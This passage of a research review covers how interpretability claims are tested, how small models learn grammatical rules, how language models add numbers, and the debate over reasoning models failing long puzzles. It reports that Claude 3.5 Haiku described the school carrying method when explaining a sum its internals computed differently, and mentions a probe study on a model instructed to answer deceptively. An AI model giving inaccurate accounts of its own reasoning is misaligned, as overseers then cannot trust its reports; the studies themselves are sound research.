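Many interpretability researchers think explanations should be tested by interventions. Li and colleagues reject that standard for their own work because their aim is to predict a model's answers. They call their position *instrumentalist*. In the philosophy of science, instrumentalists hold that a theory has to predict what we observe, while realists hold that it should also describe the hidden things that produce the observations. Li and colleagues treat hierarchical structure as part of a researcher's description of the network, and they consider that description good enough if it predicts the answers. Interpretationists take a similar attitude to beliefs and desires.

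In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that causal evidence is important. They distinguish three kinds of claim: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that a change would have altered the outcome in a particular case. Each needs stronger evidence than the one before. They accept that correlations can be useful for exploration, but point out that probes often fail when the inputs change. They argue that nobody can predict when a correlation will stop holding without knowing why it holds, and that this matters most where safety is at stake.

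The bracket results offer some support to both sides. The heads' success rate fell from 85% to 73% on new training settings, the kind of failure Joshi and colleagues warn about, and nothing in the correlation indicated how large the drop would be. But the intervention results for familiar strings did not carry over to unfamiliar ones either, so causal evidence from one set of inputs may not apply to another.

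Correlation is a bad guide for changing a model's output, as opposed to predicting it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that uses the internal activity of a 9-billion-parameter model to tell whether a statement is true. They had instructed the model to answer deceptively. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists reversed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features only on the probe's list reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. The probe could still be useful to someone who only wanted to read information from the model.

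In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible, and able to predict what the model will do under new conditions. They rate four common families of methods, including probes and attention analysis, and find that none currently meets all three standards.

### The same experiment with English questions

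Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with models that write English, using a set-up from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). The task is to turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should write "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or it can move the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the rule of English grammar. In this sentence, both rules move "does".

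The two rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and moving the main one gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" As with the brackets, the training data contained only sentences for which both rules give the same result.

All 79 models in this experiment were perfect on familiar sentences and differed essentially only in their random seed. Li and colleagues checked each model for an attention head in the first three of its six layers that, just before the question began, put more than a fifth of its weight on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had one. Of these, 76% favoured the grammatical rule on unfamiliar sentences, accounting for 85% of all the models that favoured it.

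These figures are less impressive than they seem, because predicting each model's rule from the heads is only slightly more accurate than always guessing the grammatical rule. The figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models favoured that rule, so always guessing it would have been correct for about 67% of the models, compared with about 72% for predictions from the heads.

When Li and colleagues made these heads' attention uniform or replaced it with its average pattern, the models' use of the grammatical rule changed by less than one percentage point on average. The heads gave some indication of the rule but neither supported nor suppressed it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket models as "a proof of existence" rather than a general result.

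The training data can be a better guide to which rule a model learned than anything inside the model. Qin and colleagues trained models on the same questions but varied a second task, in which the models copied statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle of another clause, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", none of the 50 random seeds produced a model that learned the grammatical rule. When all of the statements had such a clause, the models strongly favoured that rule. Mixing the two kinds of statement gave less predictable results. Some runs settled on one rule, some settled on the other, and others kept switching during training, though all of them scored perfectly on familiar sentences.

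### Would more tests have been enough?

Li and colleagues knew which rule each model followed because they had tested it on the 1,000 unfamiliar strings. Even two well-chosen strings can distinguish three rules. A model that compares totals accepts both `))((` and `())(`, and a model that follows the nesting rule rejects both. A model that goes by the first symbol rejects `))((` and accepts `())(`. Models with mixed behaviour need a longer test, but this is still far less work than analysing attention. McCoy and colleagues likewise found the differences between their copies of BERT using only extra test sentences.

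Two strings are enough to tell which rule a model learned only if the tester already has the three rules in mind. Looking inside the model would have a clear advantage if it revealed rules that nobody had thought of, but the bracket experiment does not show that it can. Li and colleagues had to know the nesting rule already to define a hierarchical head. They also tried a predictor based on general statistics of attention, such as the largest weight, and it did slightly better than the heads. But they had to train it on models whose answers to the unfamiliar strings they had already recorded.

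Other work suggests that internal evidence can at least help people decide what to test. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, determines when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. They worked out how the model tracks the number of characters and found character sequences, which they call "visual illusions", that disrupt the count.

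It is also unclear how far the method extends to large models. The bracket models had at most about 153,000 parameters, and the question-forming models about 19 million. In both cases the researchers could train dozens or hundreds of similar models and see which internal patterns went with which rule. Someone judging a single commercial model has no such group to compare it with, and usually no short list of rules it might have learned.

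Results from larger models are mixed. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report success in predicting out-of-distribution behaviour from internal features that have a causal role. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

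*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that applies this question to strong mathematical models. Entrants receive an olympiad-level problem that a model has solved and have to predict whether it will also solve altered versions, for example with different side lengths for a triangle. In the organisers' first trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right about 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

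## How language models add numbers and how they say they do it

Addition is a good task for studying mechanism because the answers are easy to check and there are only a few obvious ways to get them. A model could have memorised the sums, or it could add column by column and carry, as children learn to do at school. Researchers have looked inside several models that had to answer without writing out any steps, and found methods that are not taught in school. These methods work well on small numbers, and one model uses part of its method even in texts that do not look like arithmetic. But when asked how it had added two numbers, the same model described the school method.

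### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues asked whether models calculate answers or remember them. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters. Their running example was the prompt "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B has a single token for each whole number up to 999, so it has to produce the whole answer, 158, in one run.

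The researchers first used activation patching to find the components that matter. They copied one component's activity at a time from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", into the run on "226 − 68 =". A component mattered if this made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the other prompt's answer, 38, more likely. A few attention heads copied the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produced the result.

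To measure how much of the model's behaviour this circuit reproduces, the researchers set every other component to its average activity over many arithmetic prompts. Let *S* be the score that the model gives the correct answer, divided by the highest score it gives any token. The circuit's share is

(*S*(circuit) − *S*(nothing)) / (*S*(full model) − *S*(nothing))

where *S*(nothing) is the value when every component is set to its average. The share came to 0.96 on average across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This does not mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of answers right, because the formula compares scores. The researchers also used only prompts that the full model answers correctly.

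They then examined individual neurons. An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons:

MLP output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + *a*₃*v*₃ + …

Here *a*₁ is the activation of the first neuron, which depends on the input, and *v*₁ is a fixed list of numbers that raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to answer correctly. One responds strongly to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a certain digit in the result, to an even first number or to two equal numbers.

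None of these neurons singles out 158, but several together can. In the simplified example below, each matching neuron adds one vote.

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Last digit is 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 157 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". For each operation, they compared the 3,200 most important neurons with a list of describable patterns, and 91% matched at least one. The standard was fairly loose, since a neuron counted as a match if the pattern fitted 60% of the prompts that most strongly activated that neuron. The researchers also wrote the list after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that people may see patterns that suit human ways of thinking.

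Removing neurons gave stronger evidence. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. The model still answered many of the covered prompts correctly because other heuristics supported the right answer. Accuracy on a prompt fell much more when the researchers removed neurons from several heuristics that apply to it than when they removed the same number from heuristics that do not.

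With this patchwork of heuristics, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right on numbers up to 300, but only 84% of multiplications. To find out why it fails, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that it got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failures matched more heuristic neurons on average, although the researchers had suspected that too few heuristics covered them. But the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker in the failures. A user therefore could not judge whether to trust an answer by counting the heuristics that apply to the sum.

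### Numbers as positions on a dial

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe something that looks much more like an algorithm. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98% right, and GPT-J, an older model, got 80.5%. GPT-J got only 23% right in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300 and a barer prompt.

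Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A point moving along a helix goes round in circles while also rising steadily. The models' version has one direction in which it rises and four circles, which repeat after every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. It describes a number *a* by nine quantities: *a* itself and, for each repeat length *T*,

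cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*)

Each sine and cosine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial that completes a turn every *T* numbers. To add two numbers, one adds their angles on each dial and drops any full turns. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Numbers per turn | Angle for one number | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | it is odd |
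| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it ends in 95 |

The last dial alone would be prone to error, because 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it and a small error could change the answer. On the ten-number dial they are 36° apart. 95 and 195 have the same angle on every dial, but the steady rise along the helix distinguishes them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use this system because it is more accurate than adding lengths along a line, just as people write numbers in decimal digits instead of using slide rules.

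To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activity for the first number with activity for a different number, reconstructed from the nine quantities. The score of the answer to the new sum rose by 7.21. It rose by 8.34 when they copied the actual activity for the new number, and by 3.09 when they used a nine-term polynomial instead of the helix. In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 move the two numbers' helices to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers convert it into a token.

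What happens between layers 14 and 18 is the weakest part of the account. Angles can be combined with the formula

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

On the ten-number dial, 36 and 59 have cosines of about −0.81 and 0.81, and both have a sine of about −0.59. The formula gives −1, which is the cosine of 180°. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how a small transformer can learn to add on a dial this way, using several circles at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect GPT-J does the same, but they could not isolate this step in the model.

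### Two descriptions of the same neurons

These accounts seem incompatible because one paper reports that models do not use a single algorithm, while the other identifies the algorithm they use. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models does not explain the difference. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into the same two camps and tries to connect them.

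The accounts partly describe the model at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues recorded which sums activate each neuron. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the form numbers take when they reach the neurons, and found that the input to GPT-J's most important neurons rises and falls in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron whose input peaks whenever the sum ends in 5 could be described equally well as a "last digit is 5" heuristic or as responding to the sum's position in a cycle of 10. Representing numbers by their positions in such cycles also helps explain how a neuron can respond to a property of the result, such as its last digit, before the model has produced the result.

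Researchers disagree about whether one procedure accounts for all the neurons. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from their formula, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the actual inputs. This is good evidence for rotation, but other rules may also be involved. The sum's helix also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and the helix described numbers less well in some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be only one of several methods that a model combines. Nikankin and colleagues regard such cycles as a real but partial description of a larger mechanism. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how models do arithmetic as an open problem.

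The choice between these descriptions matters mainly for predicting errors. If a model reads the ten-number dial correctly but gets the overall size of the answer wrong, its error should be a multiple of ten. The separate-heuristics description doesn't by itself predict this pattern.

### The same circuitry in other contexts

Claude 3.5 Haiku also computes the last digit of a sum separately from its approximate size. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one approximate and one precise. In the attribution graph, the approximate path combines features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" into a feature for sums near 92. The precise path detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table gives a sum that ends in 5. Together, the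 two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

*Circuit Tracing* explains that an attribution graph traces a replacement for the model, in which more interpretable components stand in for the MLPs they were trained to imitate. Anthropic says that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools instead of the model.

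The researchers then looked for other texts that activate the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where the model had to predict the minute a measurement ended. It had begun at minute 6, and earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so a likely end was minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Volume 1 would have appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. The citation contains no plus sign, and the model has to supply the journal's starting date from memory.

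The researchers showed that the feature affects the prediction by replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

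This reuse is better evidence of generality than a high score on sums in one format. A model that had only memorised strings such as "36 + 59 = 95" could not apply them to a journal citation. But the evidence is limited to a few examples, and the researchers do not know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, which it must do before it can use its skill at adding.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested for reuse more systematically by giving three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied greatly with the format. Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Removing these shared neurons quickly disrupted the calculation, while removing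 the same number of random neurons had little effect.

They then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity at the last position from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that the model fails when this circuit is in the wrong state. But the copied neurons are in the second half of the model, where the answer forms, so copying their activity may simply have transferred the right answer. The result shows that these neurons can deliver an answer in any of the formats, but not what went wrong earlier in the failed run.

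### Carrying in long sums

All of the models above had to produce a small number in a single step. Longer numbers take several tokens, and models write them from left to right. Carrying goes from right to left, so a model that answers directly has to compute whether to carry into a column before it has written the digits to that column's right.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that every leading model in its tests still added poorly as the numbers became longer. Most mistakes were of two kinds. In some, the model shifted one number relative to the other, as if the columns did not line up. In others, the model carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. The two kinds made up 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5, all of which came out in 2025.

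The borderline carries behave largely like independent risks. If a model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, and a sum contains *n* of them, the chance of getting them all right is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, for example, a model would handle 10 borderline carries without error 82% of the time, but 30 only 55% of the time. The same method could therefore look reliable on short sums and do badly on long ones.

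Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation of why borderline carries are difficult. They studied Qwen3-4B, a model that writes numbers one digit at a time, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If the columns to the right of a digit add up to *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, that quantity is

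Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11 and no columns follow, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. If they add up to 9 and 9, Φ is 0.99 and the correct carry is 0, but a slight overestimate of Φ makes the carry 1.

Suppose that the model's estimates vary randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

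P(error) = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

where *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed error exceeds *x* standard deviations. Wen and colleagues found that a σ of about 0.05 fitted the model's mistakes best. The formula then gives an error rate of about 42% when Φ is 0.99, 2% when it is 0.9 and almost zero when it is 0.5. The curve accounted for 80% of the variation in the observed rates of off-by-one errors.

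The school method does not have this weakness because it works out each carry exactly, so a column that adds up to 9 is no harder than one that adds up to 2. A model that estimates carries can match the school method on every sum without borderline carries, even when the numbers are long. A tester who knew about the estimate could look for errors with sums such as 4,444 + 5,555, where every column adds up to 9. A test without borderline cases would miss these errors.

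Wen and colleagues also trained probes to read the column sums and the carries from the model's activity. When they combined the probe's column sum with the true carry, 96% of the digits were correct, compared with 86% of the digits the model wrote. When they combined the true column sum with the probe's carry, only 90.5% were correct, so the carry was the less accurate of the two.

Researchers can sometimes read a carry from a model's activity without being able to control it reliably. Wen and colleagues could change a digit by pushing the activity towards a higher carry, and digits near a borderline needed a smaller push. But they did this in the final layer, just before the model outputs the digit, so the result reveals little about how earlier layers work out the carry. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to change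 carries in Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Probes could read the carries, but copying activity from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. A more elaborate method succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. The model may spread the carry over many components, it may not use anything that corresponds to a carry, or the intervention may have been in the wrong place. Dalton's results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

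### The school method as an explanation

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the attribution graph for 95 in this conversation showed the same features as before, with the rough estimate on one path and the last digit on the other.

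The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. The graph shows too little of the computation to rule out carrying. The explanation's clearer fault is that it omits the rough estimate, which the graph shows contributing to the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human-written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. If so, nothing in how it learned would make its explanations match its method.

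Claude's explanation is still a good justification of the answer. Someone who doubts that 36 + 59 is 95 can follow the steps and confirm it, and a child can learn from them. The explanation is inaccurate only as a description of what happened inside the model, but that matters to an engineer who wants to know which sums the model is likely to get wrong.

Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer can help produce it. Dalton compared three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B, the last of which had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for answers a program could check. On problems for which it finished its answer both ways, the last version was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its steps than when it gave only the answer. Dalton also gave each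 version the steps that another had written. All three were more accurate with the last version's steps than with the earlier versions' steps, so the last version wrote more useful steps. It was no better at using them, since all three did about equally well when given the same steps.

Dalton then prevented the models from attending to parts of their written steps. In the last version, blocking statements about carries changed what followed more than blocking random statements did. The second version was similarly sensitive to the carry statements, but its accuracy did not improve as much, so a model can depend on its written steps without getting better answers from them.

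## Puzzle tests that infer the process from right and wrong answers

The studies of addition relied on access to models' internal activity, which outsiders do not have for most leading models. Outsiders have to infer the process from the answers, often with puzzles. In 2025, researchers at Apple took wrong answers on long puzzles as evidence that reasoning models lack a general ability to solve problems. The same year, a team at the Santa Fe Institute that included Melanie Mitchell examined right answers on visual puzzles and found that many came with a rule the puzzles' designers had not intended.

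### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles because scores on mathematics benchmarks were hard to interpret. Human contestants did better on the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 problems, but models did worse. The 2024 problems may have been in the models' training data. Researchers can add pieces to a puzzle without changing its rules, and a program can check every move.

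| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, moving only forward | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for *n* = 3 |
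| Blocks World | Rearrange stacked blocks into a given order | roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

The researchers compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with counterparts that answer without a long chain of thought. For some tests they added OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. An attempt succeeded only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

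On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

The chain of thought at first grew longer as the puzzles got larger. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, it began to get shorter, even though the models usually had plenty of tokens left. This drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. In Claude's chains of thought, the correct solution to an easy puzzle often appeared early, and the model went on to explore wrong solutions. On medium puzzles the correct solution appeared late, and on hard ones it never appeared.

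Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt. Carrying out a known procedure should take less work than finding one, but accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping barely improved, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determined every move. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence than it seems, because that algorithm was a search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to do the searching.

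### Objections and Apple's revision

Lawsen (2025) wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, largely with the help of Claude Opus. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's later explanation that the reply was meant as "obvious satire", but it contained a serious objection. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so the models had received zeros for failing on impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.

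Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution takes

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens

This comes to about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so a limit of 64,000 would rule out 13 disks. But eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens, and most models had collapsed before nine. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested the Tower of Hanoi with a budget of 30,000 tokens, which never cut an answer short.

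Lawsen's fallback explanation is that the models abbreviate long answers. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This might help explain why the chains of thought became shorter, but it does not fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues report in their revised paper. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that only stopped early would have made legal moves until it stopped.

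Another objection, raised by Lawsen, is that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution but the checker accepted any valid one. The shortest solution is much harder to find, so a model that followed the instruction would have done a harder task for no extra credit.

Lawsen also asked models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the 32,767 moves. Several did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could produce the method, but not that they could carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues also note that programs for such well-known puzzles are probably in the training data.

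In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion because most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. So the impossible cases made the results look worse but did not cause the collapse.

### How far small errors explain the collapse

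The Tower of Hanoi has a simple recursive solution. To move *n* disks, one moves the *n* − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing the puzzle is

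P(success) = *p*^(2ⁿ − 1)

A model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can fall steeply as disks are added, even if its mechanism stays the same. Five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right solves the five-disk puzzle about 97% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time.

The formula fits one of Apple's results well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, which corresponds to getting 99.3% of moves right. At that rate, it would solve only about 3% of puzzles with nine disks, where Shojaee and colleagues report that it collapsed. In 25 attempts, a model with a 3% chance of success would quite often fail every time.

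Small errors would also explain why supplying the algorithm did not help with the Tower of Hanoi. If a model already has the method and fails through occasional slips, describing the method again will not prevent them. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the random choice of tokens caused the collapse by always taking R1's most probable token. R1 still collapsed, and did so slightly earlier. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but a model can also make errors when computing the probabilities, as Wen and colleagues found for carries in addition.

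However, a constant error rate does not fit all of the Tower of Hanoi results. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but with eight disks it made its first error around move 50. An error rate of 2% per move would put the first error around move 50, but the model would then solve five disks only 53% of the time. Claude's first error also came earlier with 12 disks than with 10, whereas a constant rate would put both at about the same move.

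Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits badly. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention build up with the length of a task and produce a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r*, and *q*, the number of directions in which the error can plausibly go. If *q* is 2, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

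accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

The table compares this formula with constant error rates. The last two columns are fitted to R1's result with eight disks.

| Disks | Moves | 99.9% of moves right | 99.3% of moves right | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% | 56% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 18% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% | 1% |

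When errors build up, accuracy is nearly perfect on short puzzles and then falls steeply as the puzzles get longer, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the data well, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one.

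River Crossing is harder to explain this way. With three pairs, Claude typically went wrong around move 4, although a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete all 11 moves 99% of the time. Lawsen attributes differences between the puzzles to how hard it is to choose a move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver can move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and make the only other legal move in between. This takes many steps but no search. In River Crossing, the solver has to look ahead because a legal trip can lead to a dead end.

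Shojaee and colleagues suggest instead that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. If so, the models relied on familiar solutions more than on a general method of planning. That would be the most important finding about how the models work, but the puzzle results don't show whether this explanation or Lawsen's is right. A better test would use a puzzle that rarely appears online but has a solution procedure as simple as the Tower of Hanoi's.

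Neither account of accumulating errors explains why the chains of thought became shorter. The shortening also doesn't show that the models lacked a method, since training could have taught them to give up on long tasks.

A person who understands the recursive solution would probably also make a mistake in 1,023 moves, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason. But the failures still matter to anyone who needs a long procedure carried out correctly. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab published similar results, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call this reasoning.

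### Do newer models still collapse?

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He attributed them to a quirk in how older models were trained and said models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have it. The article gives no puzzle scores for these models, so this is their developer's claim rather than an independent test result. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati also thinks newer models can follow longer series of steps, but he suspects most of them still have not learned the underlying algorithms.

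In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) independently tested models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview but none as recent as GPT-5.5, so the results do not settle whether Bubeck is right.

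Utsho and colleagues expect accuracy to decline gradually if a model follows an algorithm and abruptly if it relies on heuristics. But they also give the formula for accumulating errors and note that it makes accuracy collapse sharply in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that follows the right algorithm with occasional errors would therefore show the same abrupt decline they treat as a sign of heuristics.

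In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on a different task, reconstructing a hidden logical formula one term at a time. The models received the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's inputs and outputs. To find the next term, they had to work out what the known terms contributed to each example and remove it. With 127 known terms, this can take about 4,000 small checks. A guess would have a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

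| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Opus, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Models newer than GPT-5.5 can thus still collapse on a long calculation, at least on this task. But they were nearly perfect when they could write and run a program, so a missing method did not cause the failures.

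Koplow and colleagues showed that running the code was essential by testing two smaller models. After each model had solved one step with a program, they left the program in the conversation but prevented the model from running it again. Both models did no better than guessing on the next step. Much like the models in Apple's test that received the algorithm, the models had a working procedure but could not carry it out in text.

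Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compare allowing them to letting a student use software in an exam meant to test understanding of integration by hand. Excluding tools is reasonable for studying what a model can do on its own, but the results are less informative about a system that people use with code execution switched on, which may solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing the standard program.

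The puzzle results were also a poor guide to what later models could do on other tasks. Less than a year after Apple's paper, an OpenAI reasoning model solved an open mathematical problem. A model can do badly at repeating one step thousands of times and still do well at a long mathematical proof, because the proof depends more on new ideas than on repetition.

### Right answers from unintended rules

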